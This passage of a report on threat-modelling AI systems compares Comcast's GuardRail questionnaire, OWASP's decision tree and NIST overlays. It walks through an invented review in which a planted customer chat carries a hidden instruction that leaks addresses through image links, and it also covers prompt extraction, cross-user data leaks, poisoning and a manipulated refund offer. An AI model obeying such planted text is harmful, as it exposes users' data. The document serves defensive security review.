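A wrong answer to an ordinary question usually hides one threat, but a wrong "no" to a gating question hides the threats covered by a whole set of questions. For an application without generative AI that has users but doesn't learn continuously, wrongly answering that it has no users removes 19 of 47 questions, or 40%. The same mistake would leave a chatbot with 29 questions instead of between 48 and 51. Wrongly answering that an application doesn't learn continuously removes at least 6 questions.

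Comcast's process also has an earlier check, and ends after the usual security review if the application is judged not to be driven by AI. If that judgment is wrong, none of the questions are asked. This could easily happen with a bought product, such as a help-desk system whose supplier added a language model in its latest release.

Wrongly skipping an add-on set is hard to notice because the related questions all disappear together. If a data scientist wrongly says that nobody can mislabel the training data, the answer to a nearby question about the same data might still make the reviewer suspicious. If the team skips the whole set, the reviewer sees a shorter form with every box filled in.

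Honest teams could make these mistakes because the README doesn't define "continuously learning". Many data scientists would use the term only for a model that updates itself with each new example. The spam filter retrains in a nightly batch, so its maintainer could sincerely answer no. Two example systems in a draft outline from January (NIST, 2026) make the boundary even less clear. One predicts equipment failures, and its owner updates it according to the maintenance that machines actually needed. The other screens job applicants, and the employer updates it after interviews and hires. If the employer does this only twice a year, it is unclear whether the model counts as continuously learning, though the people interviewed and hired still change how it screens the next applicants.

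Comcast's short names could also mislead people. In its entry for the OECD's catalogue, Comcast first describes the larger add-on set as for "user interacting models" and gives the full condition only further down. A team that trained a model on billing records and read only the short name would skip all 19 questions.

### How to guard against it

No published figures seem to exist for how often teams get gating answers wrong. But a rough calculation can show how sure a team should be before it skips a set. Let p be the chance that the condition really applies, q the chance that the questions would then uncover a serious flaw, F the cost of missing the flaw, and C the cost of answering the set. Answering is worthwhile if

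p × q × F > C

If 19 answers take one working day, the questions reveal a serious flaw in one out of five applications the set applies to, and missing that flaw leads to sixty days of extra work, the team should answer the set whenever the probability p that it applies is above 1/12, or about 8%. Even a team that is 90% sure the set doesn't apply should answer it. These numbers are invented, and the threshold would be much higher if the questions rarely found anything. For most plausible values, though, a team that answers "I don't know" when asked whether the set applies should treat that as a yes.

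The calculation doesn't show that everyone should get all 57 questions, because it doesn't account for lapses in attention. People who have just written "not applicable" fifteen times may write it again without reading the question.

A better way to reduce mistakes is to ask for facts and let the reviewer classify the system. "Is the model continuously learning?" could become "When did the model last change, what data did that change use, and when will it change again?" The filter's maintainer would answer "at two this morning, yesterday's reports, and tonight", without anyone having to agree on what "continuously learning" means.

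*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on machine-learning systems, also starts with facts that a system's owner should know, such as the model's task and the type of data it processes. The owner fills in the questionnaire for one type of attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. This helps with questions about access, because a model that is closed to the public can be open to staff. Two of the questionnaire's three parts use a scale from zero to one, so an owner can answer "partly" instead of having to choose yes or no. An organisation that used such a scale to select questions would still have to choose a cut-off, and a score of 0.4 can look more precise than it is.

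The reviewer can also check the answers to the gates against other evidence. The email service's data-flow diagram shows an arrow from the users to the store of reported messages and on to the retraining job, which contradicts a "no" to either gate. The baseline answers might also contradict a "no". If a team says that its output can contain sensitive information about a person but that it uses no user data, it should have to explain where that information comes from.

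It makes sense to check "no" answers carefully because nobody complains about a mistaken one. A mistaken "yes" takes up some of the product team's time, so the team will probably object. Each "no" should therefore carry a name, a date and a one-sentence reason, and the threat-modelling team (the security staff who read the answers) should approve it before the product team starts on the remaining questions.

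### When to ask again

Answers to the gating questions can become false after the review. Suppose the inbox assistant launches without learning from its users, but six months later the developers start training it on the corrections people make to its summaries. It now learns continuously, so the formula adds at least 6 questions. Comcast lists continuous monitoring among the uses of GuardRail, but the process in GuardRail's README has no step for answering the gating questions again.

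OWASP warns that updating a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier security evidence, and recommends versioning these parts together and retesting after a change. Repeating the whole questionnaire each time would be demanding, since a team might edit its prompt every week. The gates are a handful of questions that take a few minutes, so the team could answer them at every release and do the longer sets only when an answer changes or when the release affects something the team described earlier.

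Checking the gates only at releases would miss some changes, because a supplier may replace the model behind its service, or start training on customers' prompts, while the buyer's code stays the same. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* recommends that providers have independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. Checking the gates yearly as well would catch some of these changes, but an assistant could still be in the wrong category for eleven months. Companies that depend on an outside model would do better to have the supplier notify them.

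### OWASP's decision tree

OWASP uses more gating questions than Comcast, and each one adds less. Its AI Exchange project has a decision tree of about a dozen questions, arranged by type of harm: unwanted model behaviour, leaked training data, a stolen model, leaked input data, and a few further risks. Each answer adds one or several threats to consider. One threat, the exhaustion of computing resources through overuse, is on every team's list.

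For the spam filter, the questions would identify roughly these threats. The company trains the model itself, so it must consider data poisoning and direct tampering with the model during development. It also runs the model, so it must consider tampering after deployment. Because the filter is a classifier, the company must also consider evasion. OWASP's example of worthwhile evasion is a spammer who adds certain words to an email. If the training data is sensitive, the company must also consider several ways it could leak.

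The assistant would get a different list. It is generative and reads email from strangers, so OWASP would have the team consider both direct and indirect prompt injection. If a supplier trained the model, the team also considers whether it could have been poisoned. The system adds a standing prompt and inbox messages to the model's input, so an attacker might manipulate those. Because the assistant writes text, its output might contain an ordinary web attack, such as malicious code that a browser would run.

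The company that retrieves its help pages instead of training on them is also better covered by OWASP than by Comcast's definitions. OWASP treats retrieved material as part of the training set when considering leaks, and adds nine questions for systems that retrieve documents. The questions cover whether anyone besides trusted engineers can influence the collection, whether users can retrieve passages from documents they aren't allowed to open, and what the system does when a permission check fails. If it carries on with unfiltered or cached material, an attacker can get past the check by making it fail.

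A mistaken answer in OWASP's tree usually does less harm than one in Comcast's questionnaire, because most answers control only a few threats. But some facts affect several answers. Whether the team trained or fine-tuned the model, for example, matters for unwanted behaviour, training-data leaks and model theft. A product manager who doesn't know that a contractor fine-tuned the bought model on customer emails would miss two kinds of poisoning, up to four ways for the emails to leak, and the theft of the model. Splitting one broad question into several narrow ones doesn't help much if the same misunderstanding leads to wrong answers to all of them.

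OWASP also removes threats that apply in theory but wouldn't do much harm. A team doesn't have to protect its training data from reconstruction if the data isn't sensitive. Indirect prompt injection might not need treatment if the only worry is a leak of company data and the system has no way to send data out. Comcast's gates have no such step, so a team gets the same questions however much harm an attack would do.

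Deciding which threats matter takes more judgement than saying whether the model has users. OWASP wants teams to consider what an attacker could gain, and gives the example of a patient who submits a photograph of a rash for diagnosis. The patient normally has no reason to fool the model, unless a false diagnosis would support a compensation claim against a restaurant. A security specialist may think of that exception, but a product team under pressure to launch has a reason to overlook it. The reviewer should therefore check the threats the team has dropped as carefully as the gates it has closed.

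OWASP's tree produces threats, so somebody still has to turn "consider evasion" into a question that a developer can answer with a fact. The tree would work well with questions like Comcast's. A team could use the tree to choose the topics and the questions to collect the details.

### NIST's overlays

Unlike Comcast, which layers questions, NIST layers controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance made by tailoring a more general baseline. The project covers five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers.

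NIST renamed the project on October 20, 2026. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an executive order of September 29 requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers modest systems, such as a model that predicts when a pump will fail.

The work has gone more slowly than planned. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the first overlay, on predictive AI, to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. In October, the outline was still the newest overlay document on the project's page. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

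An organisation would choose overlays by the type of AI it uses, and could combine them. The email service would need the predictive overlay for its filter and the generative one for its assistant. If the assistant could also send mail by itself, the service would need the single-agent overlay too.

NIST's layers depend on an assumption that no gating question checks. The January outline assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has put in place NIST's general controls for moderate-impact systems, meaning those where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic damage. An overlay may therefore include an extension of a control without the control itself. An organisation that lacks the general controls can follow the overlay exactly and still have gaps in its basic security. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and says it will revisit it. GuardRail's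 short infrastructure list has the same weakness.

The planned format does have one advantage over Comcast's baseline file. For each control, NIST intends to name the relevant attack in its taxonomy and the stages of the model's life when the control applies. A team that decides a control is unnecessary could then see which attack it is leaving unaddressed.

### Questions for agents with tools and memory

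An inbox assistant would get the same 48 to 51 questions from Comcast's GuardRail whether it can only write summaries or can also send mail, delete files and pay invoices, because none of GuardRail's criteria for adding question sets depends on what the model can do.

OWASP calls a system agentic if the model can specify actions that happen without a person approving each one. It treats this as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to software that plans its own work and runs in a loop. It advises asking about specific properties rather than relying on the label: whether the model can trigger actions and what harm they could do, whether the system uses outside services, takes in untrusted data or keeps a memory, and whether an action can send data out. OWASP also links to a separate guide to threats against agents.

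An add-on set could have two gating questions. A yes to "Can the model's output cause anything to happen besides showing text to a person?" would open the questions about tools. The first question is deliberately broader than OWASP's definition, because a system in which people approve every action still needs someone to check whether they read what they approve. A yes to "Can anything the system stores in one session affect a later one?" would open the questions about memory. The gates are separate because a system may have only one of these capabilities, such as a chatbot that remembers its users but has no tools, or a door camera that acts but remembers no one.

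| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| What is the worst each tool could do, and whose permissions does it use? | Every tool, the account behind it and the limits on that account |
| What enforces those limits? | Code or infrastructure outside the model; an instruction in the prompt isn't enough |
| Whose text can reach the model, including through tool results? | Every channel, with a mark against those that strangers can write to |
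| Can the model read private data and also send something out? | Every route out, including links and images whose web addresses could contain the data |
| Which actions wait for a person's approval, and what does that person see? | The actual recipient, amount or file, as well as the model's description |
| What stops the system if it keeps going? | Limits on steps, time and money, and the name of someone who can switch it off |
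| Can one agent gain permissions by asking another? | How agents prove their identity, and a rule against passing on more rights than they have |
| Can the team reconstruct what happened? | A log of the tool calls, which staff can compare with the model's stated reasons |
| What does the system remember, and who can add to it? | The kinds of entry, where they come from and how long they last |
| Can one person's session affect another's? | A test with two accounts, and a way to find and delete a bad entry |

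The question about private data combines with the one about strangers' text. OWASP uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of attacker-controlled text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out. Our email assistant would have all three as soon as it could send a message, and removing any one would block this kind of leak. A team that answered each question separately might describe all three accurately but miss the combination, so the reviewer should read those answers together.

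Memory would also expose a weakness in the existing gates. Suppose a stranger's email causes the assistant to store a false address for the accounts department. The model's weights haven't changed, so the team can correctly say that the model doesn't learn continuously. But the assistant will use the address next week, much as if somebody had trained it to. OWASP says memory sometimes acts like a source of training data, which is a good reason to give a system with memory the continuous-learning questions as well.

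Most of the questions above are about limits, because even a longer set wouldn't let a team describe everything an agent might do. OWASP notes that an agent with many tools can chain them in more ways than anyone can specify in advance. A developer can't list every message the assistant might send, but she can say which account it would use, how many messages it could send in an hour, and whether it could write to someone outside the company.

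## Where the questions came from and how experts revised them

Comcast developed Project GuardRail's questionnaire by comparing 14 existing frameworks for AI threats, producing one streamlined set of questions, and refining it through expert review. Uplavikar (2024), a member of the team, outlined this method in the abstract of a talk at an OWASP conference. The journal article on the project is *Building Guardrails in AI Systems with Threat Modeling* (Dev, Akhuseyinoglu and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted a single set of questions because existing frameworks used inconsistent terms, concentrated on different things, varied in complexity and didn't work well together. Experts reviewed the questions to simplify them and make them fit into a manual review, in which people judge the answers and the design.

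Comcast says in the project's README that it revised the questions in several rounds to settle their scope and language. Neither the README nor the abstract says who the experts were, how many took part or what they changed. A security team that copies the questionnaire therefore can't tell from the README whether a threat is missing because nobody thought of it or because an expert considered it unnecessary. But the README does list ten sources, and comparing some of them with the finished questions shows a good deal about how the questions developed.

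### How the main sources sort their questions

Few lists of threats are sorted by component. When Adam Shostack reviewed the Berryville Institute's list of 78 risks on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he called its links to elements of the system's design "a somewhat unusual property". Three of Comcast's main sources are sorted in other ways, so Comcast had to re-sort what it took from them.

Microsoft's 2019 list groups its questions by concern. The first is training data, which the team should assume an attacker has already poisoned. A typical question is "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" The next is harm to customers, online or in the physical world, with questions such as "What does trolling look like to your product/service?" The last is dependencies, meaning everything the system relies on and everything other companies build on top of it. Microsoft asks whether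 a third party could "build a façade around your model to re-purpose it" and do harm. Its example is a partner with a valid account who uses a facial recognition service to make deepfakes.

The group about training data has 16 entries, excluding follow-ups, while the groups about customers and dependencies have eight and nine. Microsoft considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and many teams trained on public data that nobody had checked. It wrote the questions as a playbook for discussions between security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap. Somebody in a discussion can explain what a question means, but Comcast's questions have to work on a form that a developer may fill in alone.

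PLOT4AI, a library of threats by Isabel Barberá, puts each threat on a card with an explanation and ways to reduce the risk. Teams can use the cards online or buy a printed deck for workshops. OECD's *PLOT4AI*, a catalogue entry, gives eight domains for the cards:

- data and data governance
- privacy and data protection
- bias, fairness and discrimination
- safety and environmental impact
- cybersecurity
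- ethics and fundamental rights
- transparency and accessibility
- accountability and oversight

The PLOT4AI library began with privacy. An early software package of its cards expands the name as "Privacy Library Of Threats 4 Artificial Intelligence", but the P now stands for "Practical". *PLOT4AI 2.0* (Barberá, 2025) describes how Barberá launched the library in 2022 with 86 threats after three years of research. ChatGPT came out seven months later, and she decided that the library needed a major update. Version 2.0 has more than 138 threats, including some for generative and agentic systems.

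STRIDE-AI, by Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani, adapts the six STRIDE categories to machine learning and sorts threats by the security property they violate. Tampering, for example, violates integrity, and information disclosure violates confidentiality. *ML Lifecycle*, an undated set of lecture slides on the method, starts with a list of assets the team wants to protect. These include training and test data, the results the model produces, the storage and the machines on the network. The team then works out how each asset could fail and which property the failure would violate.

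The slides also list the model's parameters, such as its weights, as an asset. None of GuardRail's definitions covers weights, although a method that Comcast used as a source included them. Comcast could therefore have avoided this gap without predicting a new kind of attack.

### What merging the lists involves

Uplavikar calls the comparison of the 14 frameworks a meta-analysis, which in medicine means pooling the measured results of several studies. But a threat-modelling framework is usually a list or procedure, without any measurement of how many threats people find with it. Comparing frameworks can therefore show what they contain and where they overlap, but not which works best.

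Merging the frameworks takes a lot of judgement. Somebody has to break each one into comparable items and then decide which items are duplicates. For example, a customer who supplies malicious training data and an intruder who flips the labels on existing data could be one item because both poison the model, or two because a team would defend against them differently. Merging more items makes the list shorter and less repetitive, but it also makes the questions vaguer.

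Two people can check each other by looking for duplicate items separately, but a high rate of agreement may not mean much. Suppose they start with 100 items, which make 4,950 pairs. Each person marks 50 pairs as duplicates, and they have 25 of these in common. They agree about 4,900 pairs, or 99%, but only because most pairs are obviously different. Of the 75 pairs that at least one of them marked, they agree about only a third, which is a much better measure of how reliable the merging is.

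Some of the frameworks also draw on others, so they are not all independent opinions. Comcast's sources include both Microsoft's 2019 list and *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Microsoft and Harvard researchers' catalogue of attacks and accidental failures. Microsoft says it organised its list around that catalogue, so a threat's appearance in both is closer to one opinion than two.

This matters for judging coverage. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In principle, the same arithmetic could estimate how many threats there are. If one framework lists a threats, another lists b, and m threats appear in both, the estimated total is

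N ≈ (a × b) / m

In an invented example, two frameworks list 40 threats each and have 20 in common. The formula suggests a total of 80 threats, of which the frameworks list 60, so about 20 are still missing. But the formula assumes that the two frameworks were independent. If one borrowed from the other and they share 32 threats, the estimate falls to 50, of which they list 48. Borrowing would make the lists look nearly complete even though nobody had found any more threats. The same problem affects anyone who takes broad agreement among frameworks as a sign that little is missing.

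### Fourteen frameworks, ten sources and 57 questions

The figure of 57 is a count of questions and the other two are counts of documents, so they don't conflict. A document can supply many questions, some of which may also appear in other documents. PLOT4AI had 86 threat cards at its launch. Comcast must have merged or dropped a lot of material, because even if each of its questions had come from a different PLOT4AI card, 29 cards would have been left over.

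The difference between 14 frameworks and ten sources is harder to explain, since the README describes its ten as a comprehensive list of contributing sources. Besides PLOT4AI, STRIDE-AI, Microsoft's list and *Failure Modes*, it lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a report from the European standards body ETSI, a classification of attacks by Kotenko and colleagues, and MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. The other two are *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes standard documentation for datasets, and *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which gives design advice.

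Perhaps the team compared 14 frameworks and listed only the ones it used, which would make both statements true. But the datasheets and the interaction guidelines aren't really threat-modelling frameworks. If Uplavikar didn't count them, at most eight of his 14 are on the list, and Comcast found nothing worth crediting in at least six. That is possible, given how much the frameworks overlap, but the list may also be out of date. Comcast says it will update the repository if it uses more sources. When it changed the repository on 31 December 2024, three months after the talk, the README included a link to the talk but still listed ten sources.

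The number of questions seems to have been more stable. Comcast's entry in the OECD catalogue, which the README dates to 2023, lists the same total and the same split into baseline and add-on sets. If the experts were still revising the questionnaire in 2024, they probably changed the wording or removed as many questions as they added.

The baseline set may be so mixed partly because two of its sources aren't about threats. One of the questions is whether a dataset's owner restricts its use, which is the kind of information a datasheet records. Another is whether a person can correct the model's mistakes, which product designers are ordinarily advised to allow.

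Most of the sources, including PLOT4AI's original cards, predate ChatGPT, and four are from 2018 or 2019. That probably explains why only four of the 57 questions are specifically about generative AI, and why Comcast's definitions suit a classifier better than a chatbot that reads other people's documents.

Comcast's README lists PLOT4AI only by its web address, and the library has grown much larger since Comcast first published its questionnaire. Anyone who follows the link now could easily conclude that Comcast had rejected threats that the library didn't yet contain. Shostack suggested a simple remedy in 2020, in *Threat Modeling Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He wrote that people should give these models of threats names and version numbers so that they can discuss them precisely.

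### Poisoning before and after the merger

Microsoft distinguishes targeted from indiscriminate poisoning. In a targeted attack, somebody might submit a rival's antivirus program as malware, so that the model learns to treat it as malicious and customers' computers stop running it. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants to ruin the whole dataset. In Microsoft's example, a company trains a model on oil prices copied from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices, and nothing in the training process reveals the change.

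Microsoft rates targeted poisoning as critical and indiscriminate poisoning as important, one level lower. For both, it recommends checking the training data daily for unusual changes and removing suspicious samples. It also mentions a defence, "reject on negative impact", which discards samples that make the trained model worse. It compares targeted poisoning to an intruder who has taken over one computer and remains on the company's network, to help security engineers who are new to the subject.

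STRIDE-AI treats the same threat as tampering and breaks it down in a tree. At the top is the attacker's aim, to tamper with the stream of training data. Below it are three ways to do this:

- add items with random labels
- modify existing items
- flip the labels

"Or" connects the branches, so any one of them is enough for the attack. The slides describe adding a security control as pruning the tree. A team that makes label flipping impossible has pruned one branch, but the attack remains possible until the team prunes the other two.

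The slides also rank threats with DREAD, a scoring system that Microsoft invented and later abandoned. An attack that intercepts a connection and substitutes training data scores 3 for damage, 2 for reliability, 4 for ease, 2 for the number of users affected and 5 for discoverability. The total is 16, although the scale given in the slides runs from 1 to 15. This makes the exact numbers hard to trust, but a rough ranking can still help a team decide where to start.

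Comcast's baseline set covers poisoning in its questions about the data's origin, completeness, mislabelling and recovery. Under completeness, Comcast asks for a review of changes, which covers the branches for adding and modifying items. The question about mislabelled data covers flipped labels.

Comcast kept most of the threat's content but lost the connections between its parts. The question about labels is in the model group and the one about completeness is in the data group, and the questionnaire doesn't indicate that they cover alternative routes to the same result. A team might test thoroughly for flipped labels and believe it has dealt with poisoning, while anyone can still add new records. The recovery question also no longer distinguishes targeted from indiscriminate poisoning. Microsoft's question about how the team would know its data had been poisoned is more useful, because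 targeted poisoning is easy to miss.

### What simplifying did to the wording

Several of Comcast's questions are so similar to Microsoft's that they probably came from there, although the README doesn't give a source for each question.

| Microsoft, 2019 | Comcast | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "How do you recover from adversarial contamination of your training data?" | "Is there a recovery plan in case training data is contaminated?" | A team can now answer with one word |
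| "Does the model only output results necessary to achieving its goal?" | "Have you tested if the model output shows information beyond its intended goal/scope?" | A team needs to have run a test |
| "Can your model output sensitive data?" | "Can the model output carry any sensitive information about a person?" | Narrower, since it leaves out company secrets |
| What would make the model return a result that "tricks your service into denying access to legitimate users"? | Could anyone modify the model "to prevent legitimate users from accessing"? | The attacker now changes the model, where before it was enough to fool it |

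The change to the question about output clearly improves it. A developer could answer Microsoft's version with an opinion, whereas Comcast's is about something the developer did. Asking about personal information is also clearer than asking about "sensitive data", which some teams might take to mean only passwords. But the team behind our email service could truthfully answer no to the question about personal information even if its assistant could reveal an unannounced merger, because that leak need not reveal anything about a person.

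The recovery question got worse in Comcast's version. Microsoft's version starts with "how" and has follow-ups on whether the team can isolate the contaminated material and retrain the affected models, and whether it can return to an earlier version. A developer who has never thought about recovery would have trouble answering it. Comcast's version is shorter and easier to read, but the same developer can answer "yes" because the company has a general backup policy. Comcast's explanation restores some of the detail for people who read it.

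The merging seems to have introduced an error into the question about lockouts. Microsoft describes an attacker who modifies a query to get a desired response from a finished model. One of its examples is trolls who teach a system to ban certain words, so that it locks out innocent users whose names contain them. Somebody at Comcast may have condensed two sentences into one and applied "modify" to the model instead of the query. A team that restricts access to its model file could then answer that it's safe, even though the attack doesn't require access to that file.

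Expert review should catch this sort of mistake, because anyone who reads the question and its explanation together can see that they don't match. The mistake was still in the file at the start of 2025.

### What expert review can establish

Shostack wasn't part of Comcast's review, but he commented on Microsoft's list as a reviewer would, and he published his reasons. He noticed that three of the eight questions about harm to customers were about trolling or bad publicity. He linked this imbalance to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. He also noticed that the list said very little about bias, such as a facial recognition system that works less well for some racial groups.

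Shostack also found a doubtful claim in *Failure Modes*. *Failure Modes* says that an attacker needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray image so that a model detects disease in a healthy patient. Shostack drew a diagram of how such a system would probably work. An attacker could alter a copy of the image, but to affect the diagnosis he would have to put it back, which requires permission to write to the hospital's image store. A data scientist who believed the original description might have worked on making the model more robust without securing the image store.

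Expert review can therefore show that a question is unclear, that a list gives too much space to one problem, or that an attack wouldn't work as described. It can also show that people who know the field agree a threat is worth asking about. A reviewed list therefore deserves more trust than one nobody has reviewed.

Experts aren't ideal judges of whether other people will understand a question. A security engineer and a data scientist could each approve a question about "data leakage" without noticing that the other reads it differently. To find out whether a question is clear, researchers would have to ask some developers to answer it and compare their answers with their systems.

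Shostack's other main criticism was about timing. Many of Microsoft's questions were meant for a review, so readers might think threat modelling happens just before launch and is led by a security adviser. He rewrote some of them in the future tense, changing "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" to "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" He also added a question about what the team will do each time it takes on another source of data.

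Comcast had several years to learn from this, and it describes GuardRail's items as requirements to meet during the design phase. But several baseline questions begin with "Have you tested" or "Did you test". A team still designing its system has no model to test, so it can only answer no, or postpone the question and perhaps forget it. "How will you test" would work at that stage, and the reviewer could ask for the results later.

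The greater limit is that experts judge only the questions they are given. Since Comcast's review was meant to simplify the questions, the experts may have spent little time looking for missing ones. A list of clear and relevant questions can still leave out the theft of model weights. Even a complete list might not work in practice, because a team can misread a good question or answer it carelessly. Experts can predict that a list will help people find threats, but that prediction has to be tested with people who use the list.

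Recognition from outside organisations doesn't settle this either. The README cites a mention of GuardRail in the playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but that framework is one of GuardRail's ten sources, so it isn't surprising that the two fit together. The OECD catalogue includes both GuardRail and PLOT4AI, with a notice that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists. Its PLOT4AI page has a space for examples of the library in use, but no one had submitted any.

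## How a manual review uses the answers

The README for Project GuardRail gives the order of a review but doesn't include a completed one. Comcast describes five steps:

1. Security staff carry out the usual review, including the ordinary threat models for security and privacy.
2. Somebody decides whether the application uses machine learning. If it doesn't, the review ends.
3. The developers answer the baseline set.
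4. The developers answer any add-on sets that apply.
5. The threat-modelling team receives the answers and reviews them.

The organisation then puts protective measures in place, depending on the results.

Comcast doesn't say who makes the decision in the second step. The security reviewer is probably a better choice than the developers, who may not think of their application as machine learning if it only sends requests to another company's model. The README also has no rules for asking follow-up questions, rating findings or deciding who fixes them, so an organisation that adopts the questionnaire has to find those elsewhere.

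### An invented review

Suppose an online bicycle shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and repairs. The shop, its answers and its findings are invented, but the questions come from Comcast's baseline set. The assistant runs on a bought language model hosted by its supplier. For each question, the shop's software searches a collection of company documents and sends the model the best passages, along with the customer's order record. The collection contains help pages, repair manuals and past chats that customers marked as helpful. Nobody retrains the model. The developers get between 48 and 51 questions, as they would for the inbox assistant.

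One question is whether the entire dataset comes from within the organisation. The developers write "not applicable", because they don't train anything. But the data-flow diagram from the ordinary review shows an arrow from customers' chats to the document collection, so the reviewer asks who can write the text that the assistant reads. Any customer can, by chatting with the assistant and then pressing the "helpful" button. A developer uses a test account to plant a chat with a hidden instruction to add an image to the answer whenever someone asks about brakes, and to put the customer's delivery address in the image's web address. When someone asks about brakes from a second test account, the browser loads the image and sends the delivery address to whoever runs that website.

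The developers answer the question about recovering from contaminated data with "yes, nightly backups". The reviewer asks when they last restored the collection, and how they would find the customers who had received answers based on a bad document. They have never restored it, and the assistant doesn't record which documents it uses. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, Sotiropoulos recommends that chatbot developers log search terms and document identifiers and keep versioned copies of smaller collections.

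The reviewer then turns to the model questions. The team says it has documented its third-party dependencies and attaches a list of 140 software packages, but the list omits the language model. When the reviewer asks which version of the model the assistant uses, the team answers "whatever is latest". The supplier could therefore replace the model at any time, and nobody at the shop would test the new one. Comcast also asks what somebody without the source code could learn about the training data or the algorithm. The developers report that a tester got the assistant to recite its system prompt, and that they have since told it to keep the prompt secret. The reviewer reads the prompt and finds that it contains a working discount code for angry customers.

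On output, the team says it tested whether the assistant reveals anything beyond its intended scope and found no problems in 200 questions. The reviewer asks to see the questions and finds that they are all ordinary and all came from one account. She has the team try again with two accounts, one of which tries to get the assistant to repeat what the other wrote. The assistant gives out the other customer's phone number in 3 of 50 attempts. On the consequences of failure, the team answers that a wrong reply "might annoy a customer". She asks whether the assistant could promise money, and a tester persuades it to offer a full refund on a two-year-old bicycle, though a member of staff would still have to approve the payment.

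The first infrastructure question is whether the application uses separate hardware. The developers write that they don't know, because the supplier runs the model. The reviewer asks how long the supplier keeps the shop's prompts and who can read them, but nobody on the team has seen the contract. The second question is whether there are resources to maintain the code. The developers answer yes, but the reviewer learns on further questioning that these resources are two contractors who leave in March.

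The reviewer records eight findings.

| Component | Finding | Severity on Microsoft's scale | Owner | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A customer can plant text that sends another customer's address to a stranger | Critical | Developer in charge of document search | Chats removed from the collection, outside images blocked, and the attack fails when repeated |
| Data | The shop can't trace the effects of a bad document | None | Data engineer | A timed restore, and a log linking answers to documents |
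| Model | The supplier can change the model without the shop testing it | None | Machine-learning engineer | A fixed version, with tests before each change |
| Model | The system prompt contains a discount code | None | Product manager | A new code, kept outside the prompt |
| Output | One customer can extract another's messages | Important | Developer in charge of document search | A larger test with two accounts |
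| Output | The assistant can promise refunds | None | Head of customer support | A decision on whether the shop honours such promises, and a notice to customers |
| Infrastructure | Nobody knows who can read the prompts | Not yet known | Purchasing manager | A written answer from the supplier, and a contract term |
| Infrastructure | Nobody will maintain the code after March | None | Head of engineering | A named successor with time set aside |

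### Severity and priority

The severities come from Microsoft's "bug bar" for AI, a scale for rating vulnerabilities reported in its products, which Microsoft announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Under the current version, Microsoft rates prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim having to do anything. The rating is Important if the victim has to click on something, and no severity is listed if the attacker can only influence the output.

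The planted chat is therefore Critical if asking about brakes counts as normal use of the assistant. If the chat window showed links but didn't load images, the victim would have to click, and the same flaw would be Important. The refund promise has no severity because only the output changed. The leaked phone number is what Microsoft calls input extraction, which is Important when the data is confidential and Low when it is general or public. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, so the shop's problem is that somebody put a secret in the prompt.

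Only two of the eight findings get a rating, because several concern missing safeguards and the scale is for flaws found in a product. The scale also has no entry for data poisoning. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describe poisoning in an earlier Microsoft guide to sorting AI security problems, but give it no severity rating and refer readers to the newer scale. A team reviewing a spam filter would have to use the ratings in Microsoft's 2019 question list or set its own.

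Siddhi and Coles's *Threat Modeling at Scale* distinguishes severity, the impact of a flaw, from priority, which is how soon to fix it. A shop like this one needs both scales, because the contractors' departure has a deadline but no severity on Microsoft's scale. The paper also recommends linking threats that are worse together. The planted chat and the missing log are an example, since without the log the shop couldn't tell whose addresses a real attacker had obtained.

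Many organisations set priority by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises against this for very large systems, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends setting priority by impact and using likelihood to choose the kind of response, because people can handle rare but severe failures one at a time, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Likelihood probably deserves more weight in a small organisation, which can't treat every severe but remote possibility as urgent.

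Each finding should also become a task in the system the developers already use to plan their work. Siddhi and Coles warn that developers slow down when they can't tell from a requirement whether they have met it. For example, developers can't tell when "Make document search more secure" is finished, but they can repeat the brake test and see whether it succeeds.

### What turns an answer into evidence

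A reviewer learns from a bare "yes" only what the developer believes, or wants her to believe. Evidence is something another person could check, and some kinds are stronger than others. For the shop's backups, a written policy shows that somebody intended to make copies, a log shows that the copying job ran last night, and only a successful restore shows that the copies work.

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a blog post about a small program that recognises huskies in photographs, illustrates the difference between accepting an answer and testing it. The blogger considered uploaded photographs safe because the program keeps them briefly in memory and never saves them. That is a reasonable answer to a question about storage, but the post also suggests that a tester check whether copies have ended up in temporary folders.

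For audits of companies that build models, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) list model documentation, training datasets, usage logs, security settings and output tests as evidence. The evidence must be traceable to particular versions of the model and its data. A test result should therefore come with its date, the model version, the inputs, and the number of attempts and failures. After a fix, the Alliance calls for a follow-up assessment with results from before and after.

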